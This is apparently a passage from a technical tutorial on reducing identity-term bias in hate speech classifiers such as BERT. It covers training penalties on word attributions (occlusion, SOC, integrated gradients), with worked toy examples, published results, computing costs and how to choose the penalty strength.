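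Many of these terms had little effect on the original network, so a ranking by weight would probably have missed them. The mean attribution of "lesbian" was 0.012 and that of "teenage" 0.030, compared with 0.272 for "gay". Such terms are still worth including, because a term with a low attribution in one network may have a high one when the training changes. For comparison, Liu and Avci trained a network without the penalty but made every comment containing an identity term count ten times as much in the loss. The attribution of "homosexual" rose from 0.085 to 0.388 and that of "queer" from 0.071 to 0.28.

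Liu and Avci acknowledge two weaknesses. Someone has to write the list by hand, which gives it the same drawbacks as a blacklist. The classifier also learns to ignore an identity term even when a writer uses it as an insult, as schoolchildren sometimes do with "gay".

Wang and colleagues chose words that let them compare black and white people, women and men, and Christians, Muslims and Jews. They took the words from two earlier studies of social bias, with 222 words for each gender. Because they had words for every group in a comparison, they could swap one group for another when measuring individual unfairness. Vocabulary size may matter less than one would expect, since their results changed little when they penalized only five pronouns instead of the full gender vocabulary.

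Wang and colleagues also dropped texts that refer to a group with a slur or another derogatory expression, because they considered such expressions legitimate evidence of toxicity. Kennedy and colleagues left slurs off their list but kept the posts that contain them. Wang and colleagues also removed texts that named more than one of the groups being compared. These rules make it easier to assign each error to a group, but they exclude some of the texts that a classifier has to handle in practice. For example, they would exclude the Gab post that called black people backward, because it also mentions white people. The results are therefore weaker evidence about posts in which neutral names and slurs occur together.

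A practitioner can combine the approaches by starting with the highest-weighted group names in the training data, then adding their other forms and the corresponding majority groups. The test set should also cover groups that aren't on this list. Kennedy and colleagues selected their news articles with the same 25 terms that they penalized, and the instructions for their code recommend using the same keyword file to build a substitute for those articles. A test set built this way can't reveal false positives for groups that the designer forgot, such as disabled people.

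### Deleting the terms instead

The simplest remedy is to delete the listed terms from every text. Kennedy and colleagues tested this on the linear classifier by deleting random subsets of the Gab list, from none of the terms to all 25, with five subsets of each size. They measured F1 on the Gab test posts and accuracy on the news articles. As false positives on the news fell, detection of hate speech on Gab got worse.

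The table compares deleting no terms with deleting all of them, and makes the same comparison for Stormfront. The error rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Linear classifier | News articles wrongly flagged | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Hateful posts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, all words | 24.4% | 10.3% | 43.3% | 59.6% |
| Gab, 25 terms deleted | 10.3% | 13.3% | 47.8% | 53.4% |
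| Stormfront, all words | 33.2% | 13.9% | 41.9% | 45.2% |
| Stormfront, 10 terms deleted | 18.7% | 13.8% | 44.3% | 43.9% |

Deleting the terms cut false positives on the news by more than half for the Gab classifier and by almost half for the Stormfront one, so the listed words had evidently caused many of the errors. On Gab posts, however, the Gab classifier missed 178 of the 372 hateful ones instead of 161 and wrongly flagged 161 harmless ones instead of 125. A likely reason is that Gab contains many insults aimed at politicians or other users. Without the group names, the classifier has less information to distinguish these from attacks on Jews or Muslims, and it may give more weight to the insults themselves. The losses on Stormfront were small.

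The news figures combine all the terms, but anyone who repeats the experiment can compute a rate for each term, because the test file has a column with the keyword used to select each article.

The experiment is also an easy way to check a new list. If deleting the terms hardly reduces false positives on harmless mentions, the errors probably come from other words, and a penalty on the listed terms is unlikely to help much.

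The drop in F1 is the main argument for using a penalty instead of deletion. Group names carry information that a classifier needs, and deletion removes it from every sentence. Liu and Avci also saw performance fall when they replaced all identity terms with a single placeholder. They compare this replacement to "hard ablation" and their own penalty to "soft ablation", which keeps some of the information.

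This argument only works for a classifier that can respond to combinations of words. In a linear classifier, "Muslim" has the same weight in every post, so forcing its contribution to zero would be the same as deleting it. BERT can in principle give the word little weight by itself and still raise the score when it appears with a call for violence. Deletion still has one advantage over the penalty. It makes two sentences identical if they differ only in which listed term they contain, so the classifier must give them the same score, while the penalty only pushes their scores closer together.

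## Computing a word's contribution to a prediction

Once the word list exists, the program needs an attribution for every listed word in every training text. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute one, and these can give quite different numbers for the same word. The examples below all use the harmless sentence "My Muslim friends hate rain" and an invented classifier that is simple enough to check by hand. It reacts only to "Muslim" and "hate":

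s = min(m + h + 2 × m × h, 3)

Here s is the hate score, m is 1 when "Muslim" is present and 0 when the program masks it, and h works the same way for "hate". Either word alone gives a score of 1. Together they would give 4, but the formula caps the score at 3. The product makes the two words count for more together than separately, which helps the classifier recognize real attacks on Muslims. The cap represents the way a network's output stops rising once the evidence is strong. With a threshold of 2, this classifier wrongly flags the sentence.

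### Occlusion

Occlusion compares the score of the text with its score after the program has masked one word:

A(w) = s(x) − s(x without w)

In the example, masking "Muslim" lowers the score from 3 to 1, so its attribution is 2. The attribution of "hate" is also 2. The two attributions add up to 4, which is more than the 3-point difference between the whole sentence and an empty one, because both include the effect of the two words appearing together.

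The program must replace the masked word with something, usually a special padding or mask symbol. The resulting text is unlike most of the network's training data, so part of the change in score may come from the unusual input rather than from the word's removal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises this concern about tests that alter parts of an image.

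A word's measured contribution also depends on which score the program compares. Kennedy and colleagues use BERT's output for "hate" minus its output for "not hate", before the conversion to probabilities. Suppose a word raises this difference by 2. In a borderline text, the probability of hate might rise from 27% to 73%, but in a text that already looks hateful, it might rise only from 98.2% to 99.8%. An attribution based on probabilities, like those used by Liu and Avci and by Wang and colleagues, can therefore be tiny even when the word strongly influences the network.

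Occlusion measures a word's effect in one sentence, which can be misleading about the word itself. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, give the example of a negative film review containing "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the review look less negative, so occlusion counts "interesting" as a negative word.

### Sampling and Occlusion

Jin and colleagues developed Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) to separate a word's own contribution from that of its neighbours. It works as follows:

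1. Choose the word to score and a window of neighbouring words. In the example, the word is "Muslim" and the window covers the rest of the sentence. In a longer post, the words outside the window stay as they are.
2. Use a language model to generate new neighbours that fit the chosen word and the words outside the window. Repeat this K times.
3. Score each of the K versions twice, once with the chosen word and once with the word masked.
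4. Subtract the second score from the first in each version, and average the K differences.

As a formula, with x(k) for the k-th version:

A(w) = (1/K) × Σ [s(x(k)) − s(x(k) without w)]

Suppose K is 5 and only one of the five versions contains "hate", as in "Many Muslim voters hate taxes". The difference for that version is 3 − 1 = 2. The other four resemble "Her Muslim neighbours baked bread", and each has a difference of 1 − 0 = 1. The average is 6/5 = 1.2, compared with 2 for plain occlusion. The invented classifier adds 1 for "Muslim" in any context, and the SOC average is close to that amount.

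The result depends on the language model's training data. A model trained on Gab would presumably put hostile words around "Muslim" more often than one trained on newspapers. If four of the five versions contained "hate", the attribution would be 1.8 instead of 1.2. Jin and colleagues trained a small language model on the classifier's own training data. They could have taken real contexts from those data instead, but many phrases occur too rarely for that.

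The estimate also depends on chance. If one context in five is hostile on average, the typical sampling error in the example is about 0.18 with 5 samples and 0.09 with 20. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and a window of 10 words. In their tests, more samples improved the results, while a wider window helped at first and then made little difference. Filling the window with padding instead of sampled words worked much worse. Kennedy and colleagues used 20 samples and a window of 20 to analyse finished classifiers, but reduced both to 5 during training, so the penalty acts on a rougher estimate than the one in their tables of important words.

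To test SOC, Jin and colleagues compared the attributions of single words in BERT with the weights of a linear classifier that ignores word order. The correlation for SOC was 0.63 on film reviews and 0.70 on restaurant and business reviews, against 0.22 and 0.38 for occlusion. A linear classifier gives each word the same weight everywhere, so this comparison favours a method that averages over contexts. It is good evidence that SOC measures a word's general effect, but not that it explains a single prediction better. On whole phrases from the film reviews, attributions had a correlation with human ratings of 0.66 for SOC and 0.41 for occlusion.

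### Input times gradient

A gradient shows how fast the score changes when an input changes very slightly. BERT represents each word piece by a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Input times gradient multiplies each of these numbers by the corresponding gradient and adds up the products:

A(w) = Σ e(d) × ∂s/∂e(d)

The sum runs over the numbers e(d) in the word's embedding. In the invented classifier, each word has one number, m or h. When both are 1, the formula has already reached its cut-off, so reducing m slightly leaves the score at 3. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the attribution of "Muslim". A penalty on this attribution would correct nothing, even though masking the word would lower the score by 2.

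Sundararajan and colleagues show the same problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. A real network's output is rarely perfectly flat, but its gradients can be very small where it has levelled off.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. The method starts from an empty input, moves in a straight line to the real one, and averages the gradient along the way:

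A(w) = Σ (e(d) − e₀(d)) × ∫ ∂s/∂e(d) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The program evaluates the gradient at the input x₀ + t × (x − x₀). Here x₀ is the empty input, and e₀(d) is the corresponding number in it. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an empty input with all-zero embeddings. No real word has such an embedding, but they observe that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

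In the example, m and h rise together from 0 to 1, so the score at point t is 2t + 2t² until it reaches 3 at about t = 0.82. The gradient for "Muslim" is 1 + 2t up to that point and 0 afterwards. Its average over the whole path is 1.5, which is the attribution of "Muslim". "Hate" also gets 1.5, since the formula treats the two words alike. The two attributions add up to 3, which is exactly the difference between the sentence's score and that of the empty input. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients but generally not for occlusion.

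A computer approximates the average by evaluating the gradient at a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points give 1.52 in the example, and five give 1.60. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in scores and using more points if they don't. Liu and Avci used 50 points.

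Occlusion is closely related to the two gradient methods. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that occluding one input gives that input's value times the average gradient as it alone rises from zero. In the example, h stays at 1 while m rises. The gradient is 3 for the first two thirds of the rise and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2, which matches the occlusion result. Integrated gradients raises the inputs for all the words together, while input times gradient uses only the gradient at the end point.

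Both gradient methods produce a value for every number in a word's embedding, and the program has to combine these values into one attribution. Adding or averaging them preserves the sign, whereas the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is never negative. If a word's embedding had three numbers with contributions of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the sum would be 0 and the L2 norm about 0.65. The word would appear to have no effect if the program used the sum, but the norm is positive because the network responds to the word in ways that cancel out in this text.

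### Attention weights

BERT's layers combine information from different words by means of attention weights, so these seem an obvious measure of importance. When a layer updates the marker at the front of the text, the weight of word j is

a(j) = exp(r(j)) / Σ exp(r(i))

where r(j) is a match score that the network computes from the representations of the marker and word j. The sum runs over all words i. Suppose the match scores are 2 for "Muslim" and "hate" and 0 for the other three words. "Muslim" and "hate" then get a weight of 0.42 each and the others 0.06 each.

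Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether "Muslim" raised or lowered the hate score. The base version of BERT also computes 144 sets of weights for each text, which the program has to average or trace through the layers. After the first layer, the representation at the position of "friends" may already contain information from "Muslim", so a low weight on "Muslim" doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar point about an older type of network, in which a word can influence the output through several routes besides attention.

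### Choosing a method for identity terms

The table compares the methods. The last column concerns training, which requires the derivative of the attribution with respect to the network's own weights.

| Method | Attribution of "Muslim" | Context | Sign | Use in a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | this sentence | yes | direct |
| SOC | 1.2 | average over sampled neighbours | yes | direct |
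| Input times gradient | 0 | this sentence | yes for the sum, no for the L2 norm | needs second derivatives |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | this sentence, faded in from an empty input | yes for the sum, no for the L2 norm | needs second derivatives at many points |
| Attention | 0.42 | this sentence | no | direct |

The treatment of context matters for identity terms because "Muslim" is relevant evidence in some sentences and not in others. The invented classifier gives a score of 3 to both "My Muslim friends hate rain" and "I hate every Muslim", and the occlusion attribution of "Muslim" is 2 in both. If a penalty pushed this attribution to zero in every possible sentence, the classifier would give each text the same score with and without the word, which amounts to deleting it. In practice, the ordinary loss counteracts the penalty, so the attribution doesn't reach zero everywhere, but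 the penalty still discourages the classifier from relying on the word, both where it is relevant and where it isn't.

A penalty on SOC leaves the classifier freer to use a word in some contexts than a penalty on word removal does. Suppose that after training, "Muslim" adds 0.8 to the score in the one hostile context out of five and subtracts 0.2 in each of the other four. The average is zero, so the penalty is zero, yet the classifier still treats the word as evidence of hate speech when the context is hostile. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this may be why their classifier detected hate speech better with SOC than with word removal.

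The same freedom is also a weakness, because a low SOC attribution shows only that a word has little effect on average. The word can still give individual harmless sentences a high score. For example, "Muslim" may add 0.8 to the score of "My Muslim friends hate rain" because that sentence also contains a hostile word. A practitioner can look for such cases by running plain occlusion on real harmless texts.

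The sign of a word's attribution shows whether the word raises or lowers the score, which is useful for inspecting a classifier. The sign matters less for the penalty of Kennedy and colleagues, which squares the attribution and so pushes it towards zero whether it is positive or negative.

Some methods are hard to use in training. Wang and colleagues used three methods only to analyse classifiers because they could not easily differentiate them. KernelSHAP estimates each word's contribution from the scores of many partly masked copies of the text. DeepLift compares the activity inside the network with its activity on an empty input, and DecompX follows each word's share of the internal representations from layer to layer. SOC avoids this difficulty even though it samples words at random, because the sampled words are fixed inputs by the time the classifier scores them, and the program only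 has to differentiate the scores.

### Computing costs

Wang and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to compute attributions for 200 comments, one at a time, on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. They compared BERT with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that they prompted to classify the comments. The table gives the averages per comment.

| Method | BERT: seconds | BERT: memory | Qwen3-4B: seconds | Qwen3-4B: memory |
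|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.027 | 0.5 GB | 0.112 | 16.6 GB |
| Input times gradient | 0.025 | 0.6 GB | 0.236 | 19.6 GB |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 7.0 GB | 1.784 | 101.7 GB |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 0.5 GB | 1.374 | 20.0 GB |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 0.5 GB | 4.204 | 15.6 GB |
| DecompX | 0.074 | 7.2 GB | not tested | not tested |

Occlusion is the slowest method on both models, but it needs the least memory on Qwen3-4B and about as little as any on BERT. It runs the network again for each word it masks, whereas input times gradient computes the attributions of all words in one forward and one backward pass. At these speeds, analysing 100,000 comments by occlusion would take about nine hours with BERT and almost five days with Qwen3-4B. Input times gradient would take about 42 minutes with BERT and six and a half hours with Qwen3-4B. Integrated gradients is quick on BERT, but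 on Qwen3-4B it needed two processors even with a memory-saving technique.

A penalty that uses occlusion needs less computation than these figures imply, because it covers only the listed words. A text with one identity term needs one extra run of the network. Wang and colleagues masked all the identity terms in a text at once, so a text needs only one extra run however many terms it contains. But opposite effects can then cancel out. If "gay" raises the score of a sentence about gay and straight couples by 0.3 and "straight" lowers it by 0.3, masking both leaves the score unchanged and the penalty is zero.

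Wang and colleagues didn't time SOC, but the computation it requires is easy to estimate. Each listed word takes two runs per sample, so 5 samples take 10 runs and 20 samples take 40. Generating the neighbours with the language model takes additional time.

### Faithfulness and the detection of bias

A natural choice is the most faithful method, the one whose attributions best reflect what the network actually used. Researchers often test faithfulness by masking words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability after masking the words with the highest attributions. Sufficiency is the drop after masking all the other words. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

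Wang and colleagues asked whether such a method is also good at revealing biased predictions. They correlated the attribution of the group's name with individual unfairness, which is measured by swapping group names. If a text contained several such names, they used the attribution furthest from zero. A high correlation means that large attributions on group names tend to occur in predictions that depend on which group the text mentions.

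The table shows their results for BERT on comments that mention black or white people. "Mean" and "L2" are the two ways of combining the numbers in an embedding.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Correlation with individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
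| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.68 | −0.36 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 4.81 | 3.02 | 0.57 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |

DecompX was the most faithful method on both tests but had the lowest correlation with unfairness in the table. Although attention did poorly on faithfulness, it matched occlusion at finding biased predictions. Ignoring the sign of the occlusion scores slightly improved their correlation with unfairness but almost eliminated their comprehensiveness, presumably because words that count against the predicted label then rank among the most important. For integrated gradients, the L2 norm was less faithful than the mean but better at revealing bias.

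Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. First, faithfulness tests judge the attributions of all the words in a text, while the bias test uses only those of group names. Second, masking a name is a different change from replacing it with another group's. Suppose a comment has a hate probability of 0.8 with either "black" or "white" and 0.3 with the word masked. A faithful method gives the name a large attribution, but the prediction is the same for both groups. They also think signed scores did worse because a method can get the direction of a word's effect wrong. Another likely reason is that individual unfairness ignores direction.

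The ranking only partly holds for other models. On Qwen3-4B, the correlation fell to 0.27 for occlusion and 0.14 for attention, and the L2 version of input times gradient was among the best at 0.32. Even 0.32 is a weak correlation, so attributions on such a model are at most a rough guide to which predictions are biased.

People may also interpret attributions differently than a program does. In a small study by Wang and colleagues, annotators used attributions to rate how much each of 48 predictions seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw unsigned occlusion scores, and 0.34 when they saw signed ones. The correlation was 0.12 with the L2 version of input times gradient, which they found the easiest to interpret.

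Training with a penalty can make attributions less informative, because it may lower a group name's attribution while the name still influences the prediction in another way. When Wang and colleagues repeated the correlation test on BERT classifiers trained with such penalties, attention had become much worse at revealing biased predictions, particularly when the penalty was applied to attention itself. Occlusion and the L2 version of input times gradient still worked. Judging a trained classifier by the same attribution that the penalty reduced is therefore risky, and swapping the group names and comparing the predictions is a safer check.

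## Adding the penalty to training

Training with the penalty uses the same network, posts and labels as ordinary fine-tuning, and only the loss differs. Kennedy and colleagues minimize

L = L′ + α × Σ A(w)²

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, α is the penalty strength, and A(w) is the attribution of word w. The sum runs over the words in the text that are on the word list, so a text with none of these words adds nothing to it. Squaring the attributions penalizes large ones disproportionately. Halving an attribution of 2 reduces the sum by 3, while halving an attribution of 0.2 reduces it by 0.03.

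The formula does not include the label, so the penalty applies to hateful posts as well as harmless ones. Some later methods, however, restrict it to texts that the classifier gets wrong.

### One training step

With SOC as the attribution method, a training step works as follows:

1. The program runs the network on a batch of posts and computes the classification loss.
2. It looks for listed words in each post.
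3. It computes the SOC attribution of each listed word.
4. It squares these attributions, adds them up, multiplies the sum by α and adds the result to the classification loss.
5. It computes how the total depends on each of the network's internal weights and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.

The adjustment also changes the scores of the masked versions. If a sentence scores 2 with "Muslim" and 0.8 without it, training can shrink the difference by lowering the first score or raising the second. Both reduce the penalty equally, so only the classification loss pushes the scores toward the correct label.

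Suppose the network gives the harmless sentence "My Muslim friends hate rain" a hate probability of 73%, and "Muslim" has an attribution of 1.2. The classification loss is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. The penalty is 0.14 if α is 0.1, and 1.44 if α is 1. Both terms fall when "Muslim" contributes less.

In a hateful sentence such as "I hate every Muslim", the classification loss and the penalty conflict. With the same probability and attribution, the classification loss is 0.31, or 3.1 if hateful posts count ten times as much as harmless ones. A slightly larger contribution from "Muslim" would reduce the weighted loss at a rate of 2.7 per unit, but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.24 if α is 0.1, or 2.4 if α is 1. The classification loss therefore has much more influence than the penalty when α is 0.1, but the two almost cancel out when α is 1.

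### Published settings

The table lists the settings that Kennedy and colleagues used for BERT.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 posts |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵, with the Adam optimizer |
| Weight of a hateful post | 10 on Gab, 8 on Stormfront (harmless posts: 1) |
| SOC during training | 5 samples, window of 5 words |
| α | 0.1 and 1.0 for SOC, 0.1 for occlusion |
| Validation | every 200 batches; halve the learning rate if F1 has fallen |
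| End of training | after five halvings, in practice around the third pass through the data |

The extra weight compensates for the rarity of hateful posts. They make up 8% of the Gab training set but carry 48% of the total weight. On Stormfront, they make up 13% of the set and carry 55% of the weight. The weighting also makes the classifier more likely to flag posts. If a hateful post counts ten times as much as a non-hateful one, the best policy in training is to flag any post whose true chance of being hateful exceeds 1 in 11. Because class weights alone affect false positives, a fair comparison has to use the same weights with and without the penalty.

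The validation rule may slow the network as it learns not to rely on its shortcut, because the program cuts the learning rate if the penalty lowers F1 during that time.

The loss adds up the attributions, so a post that mentions "Jews" three times can incur three times the penalty of a post that mentions it once. Wang and colleagues instead penalized the average attribution of the listed words in a text. They trained BERT for five passes through up to 8,000 comments, in batches of 8 and with the same learning rate.

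### Origins of the technique

In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced this kind of training for neural networks in general. They marked the parts of each training example that should be irrelevant to the prediction and penalized the squared gradients there. In one experiment, each training image of a handwritten digit had a grey patch in one corner whose shade revealed the digit, but the patches in the test images had random shades. An ordinary network got only 55% of the test images right. With a penalty on the patches, the network got 96% right, the same as on digits without patches.

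Two of their design decisions also apply to identity terms. They shrank irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They also used a penalty instead of deleting the marked features, since people may mark the wrong ones. If a designer lists an informative word by mistake, the classifier relies on it less but can still use it.

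Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, generalized the loss:

L = L′ + λ × Σ |A(S) − target(S)|

S can be a single word or pixel or a group of them, and the designer can choose any target value. The penalty uses the absolute difference instead of the square, so it pushes small attributions as strongly as large ones. Contextual decomposition computes the attributions by splitting the numbers in each layer into a part that comes from S and a remainder.

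One test of the method used film reviews arranged so that "she" appeared only in positive training examples and "he" only in negative ones. Penalizing the two pronouns raised accuracy from 64% to 78% on test reviews that contained them. Another test, on coloured digits, penalized single pixels but not groups of pixels, because a single pixel shows only colour while a group can show a shape. Accuracy on test images with inverted colours rose from 0.2% to 31%. For hate speech, the equivalent would be to penalize "Muslim" by itself but not its combination with a threat.

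An attribution of zero is not always the best target for fairness. Rieger and colleagues also trained a network to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, and encouraged it to give race and its interactions more weight. The false positive rate fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white ones, which narrowed the gap from 25 points to 19. When race was hidden from the network, the rates were 44% and 23%. A likely reason is that other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups, so a network can interpret them better when race is one of its inputs. These are averages of only five training runs on one dataset, but they suggest that making a network ignore a group does not ensure that it treats the group equally.

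Kennedy and colleagues considered the attribution methods of Rieger and colleagues and of Liu and Avci either incompatible with BERT or too inefficient for training, so they used occlusion and SOC instead.

### Occlusion and SOC in a toy model

A small formula shows what these two penalties do to a classifier:

s = a × I + b × D + c × I × D

I is 1 if the text contains an identity term and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the text contains a demeaning word near where the identity term is or could be, and 0 otherwise. The number a is the effect of the identity term alone, b is the effect of the demeaning word alone, and c is the extra effect of the two together. A good hate speech classifier needs a large c, because a demeaning word is much stronger evidence of hate speech when it occurs next to a group's name.

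Under plain occlusion, the attribution of the identity term depends on the context:

- without a demeaning word: A = a
- with a demeaning word: A = a + c

If the training data contain both kinds of text, the penalty is zero only if a = 0 and a + c = 0, so c must be zero too. This leaves s = b × D, the same classifier that deleting the identity term would produce.

SOC replaces the neighbouring words with sampled ones. If a share p of the sampled contexts contains a demeaning word, the attribution is on average

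A = a + c × p

This is zero whenever a = −c × p, however large c is. For example, if c = 4 and p = 0.05, a has to be −0.2. The table compares a biased classifier (a = 3, b = 1, c = 1) with the results of the two penalties, assuming b stays at 1 and each penalty reaches zero.

| Text contains | Biased classifier | Occlusion penalty | SOC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity term only | 3 | 0 | −0.2 |
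| demeaning word only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 5 | 1 | 4.8 |

With a threshold of 2, the biased classifier wrongly flags a harmless mention of the group. The occlusion penalty corrects this, but the classifier then misses the attack. With the SOC penalty, it classifies all three texts correctly.

The penalty allows a large c, but the network has to learn the combination from the labels. In practice, the occlusion penalty doesn't reach zero, so the two methods differ only in degree. A weak occlusion penalty may preserve more of the combination than a strong SOC penalty.

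The negative value of a would also make attacks that rely on insinuation harder to detect. If hostile contexts are common and p is 0.3, a must be −1.2 when c is 4. Naming the group then lowers the score considerably unless the network recognizes a demeaning word nearby.

### Where the advantage of SOC shrinks

The toy calculation uses the exact average over contexts, but the program estimates it from five samples. A few hostile contexts more or less change the estimate, and the penalty squares the result. If the contexts are independent, the average squared attribution is

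(a + c × p)² + c² × p × (1 − p) / K

where K is the number of samples. The first part is zero for the values in the example, but the second is 0.15 with 5 samples and 0.04 with 20. For plain occlusion, the corresponding figure is 0.76 if 5% of the training texts with an identity term have a demeaning word nearby. SOC with five samples thus still discourages the combination, but only a fifth as strongly as occlusion does. Using more samples reduces this pressure further and takes more computing time.

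A short window causes a different problem. In the sentence "Muslims moved into the flat upstairs last spring, and I hate every one of them," a window of five words leaves "hate" outside, so it appears in every sampled version. The attribution of "Muslims" is then roughly a + c, as under plain occlusion, and the penalty discourages the network from connecting the two words. BERT can treat nearby and distant words differently, so it may lose the combination only at long range. A wider window would help and needs no additional runs of the classifier, but the language model has to generate more words.

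The language model can also restore the context that sampling was supposed to remove, because Jin and colleagues sample new neighbouring words that fit the text outside the window. In a hostile post, that text makes hostile replacements more likely.

Suppose that p is 0.6 in hostile posts and 0.02 in friendly ones, with equal numbers of each, and c is again 4. A zero attribution would require a to be −2.4 in the hostile posts and −0.08 in the friendly ones. The best single value of a is −1.24, which leaves an attribution of 1.16 in hostile posts and −1.16 in friendly ones, so the average squared attribution is 1.35. The network can reduce this further only by making c smaller. With plain occlusion, the average would be 4 if every hostile post and no friendly one had a demeaning word nearby. SOC therefore keeps some of its advantage, but much less than when p is the same in every post.

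The effect is probably strongest on data like Gab's, where the language model learns from posts that are often hostile. A designer can check for it by reading a few dozen sampled contexts and counting how many are hostile in each kind of post. If the counts differ greatly, a wider window or a language model trained on more ordinary text should bring them closer.

### The variant with integrated gradients

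Liu and Avci published a similar loss a year before Kennedy and colleagues. They gave each word i a target t(i) and added

λ × Σ (A(i) − t(i))²

to the classification loss, with attributions from integrated gradients. For identity terms the target is zero. For all other words they set the target equal to the attribution itself, so the difference vanishes and the penalty leaves those words alone. The same formula can strengthen words. In a separate experiment with very little training data, Liu and Avci gave swear words and other toxic terms a target of 1, which taught the network to rely on them sooner.

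When Liu and Avci differentiated the penalty with respect to the network's weights, they treated the word embeddings at the points between the empty input and the real one as constants. The penalty therefore changes the later layers but not the embeddings, which only the classification loss can adjust. Their reasons are that differentiating through the interpolation would violate the mathematical guarantees of integrated gradients, and that the second derivatives for the embedding table are slow to compute.

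This decision probably also stops the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the embedding of "gay" towards zero, which would amount to deleting the word. Shrinking the embedding would reduce the word's attribution because the formula multiplies the gradient by the embedding. Something similar happened anyway, since after training the nearest neighbour of "gay" was the padding symbol that fills up short texts. This is presumably because training does little to keep a word's embedding distinctive when the later layers ignore the word.

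Liu and Avci set λ to one million. This is much larger than Kennedy and colleagues' α, but the two numbers are on different scales. Liu and Avci's attributions are changes in probability and can't be far above 1, while Kennedy and colleagues' are differences between BERT's raw outputs and can be several times larger. Because the loss squares the attributions, attributions ten times smaller need a penalty strength a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

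The difference in scale explains only part of the gap. Taken at face value, a λ of one million adds 1 to the loss for an attribution of 0.001. A comment adds about the same amount when the model gives its correct label a probability of 37%. A penalty this large almost forbids identity terms from contributing to the prediction. The measured attributions are consistent with this, as the mean for "gay" fell from 0.272 to 0.000.

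Liu and Avci also applied the penalty to a finished classifier by training it for two more passes with the combined loss. This worked slightly worse than using the penalty from the start, but it is more practical for a team that already has a trained model in use. It also allows a clean comparison, because the classifier before the extra training serves as the baseline.

### Training time

The table compares training times with and without a penalty. The rows come from different networks and hardware, so only the ratios are comparable.

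| Penalty | Network | Without penalty | With penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (Kennedy and colleagues) | BERT | 5 min per pass | 13 min per pass | 2.5 |
| SOC, 5 samples (Kennedy and colleagues) | BERT | 5 min per pass | 20 min per pass | 3.9 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points (Liu and Avci) | small text network | 1 min in total | 30 min in total | 30 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points (Liu and Avci) | small text network | 1 min in total | 6 min in total | 6 |
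| Squared gradients (Rieger and colleagues) | small image network | 4.7 s per pass | 11.2 s per pass | 2.4 |
| Contextual decomposition (Rieger and colleagues) | small image network | 4.7 s per pass | 17.1 s per pass | 3.6 |

SOC needs ten extra runs of BERT for each listed word, but training takes only about four times as long. Many posts contain no listed word, and the graphics card can presumably score several sampled versions together. Three training passes took about an hour on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary BERT. Memory use rose by only 7%, from 9.1 to 9.7 GB.

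Integrated gradients is slow because the program must compute second derivatives at every point along the path, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. If the ratio for 50 points carried over to BERT on Gab, one pass would take two and a half hours. Wang and colleagues tried the method only on BERT and only for race because it took so much computation.

Rieger and colleagues recommend contextual decomposition because it avoids second derivatives. But on their small image network, it was slower than penalizing squared gradients and used more memory (68 MB against 46 MB). It had the advantage when they froze a network's early layers and trained only the last ones. On a larger image network, penalizing squared gradients took so much memory that the researchers had to reduce the batch size to 16.

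None of this is a serious obstacle when using occlusion or SOC with a classifier the size of BERT. Most of the computing time comes from training the model repeatedly. Trying five penalty strengths three times each takes 15 runs, or about 15 hours with SOC on the same card.

### Choosing the penalty strength

The standard way to choose a setting such as the penalty's strength is to train with several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy or F1 on validation data. Ross and colleagues point out that this can fail here, because the validation data usually contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. The score then favours a weak penalty, or none.

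They recommend raising the strength until the penalty and the classification loss are about equally large. In their digit experiment, strengths in this range also gave the highest accuracy on test images without the misleading pattern, and setting the strength ten times too high or too low made little difference. With a much stronger penalty, the classification loss became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

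Suppose a hate speech classifier has an average classification loss of 0.4 per post, one post in five contains a listed word, and the typical attribution is 2. The average sum of squares is then 4 / 5 = 0.8, so by the rule α should be about 0.5, which is between the two values Kennedy and colleagues tried. Rieger and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 10,000, keeping each fixed during training, but they suspect that training would be more stable if the strength were proportional to the current classification loss.

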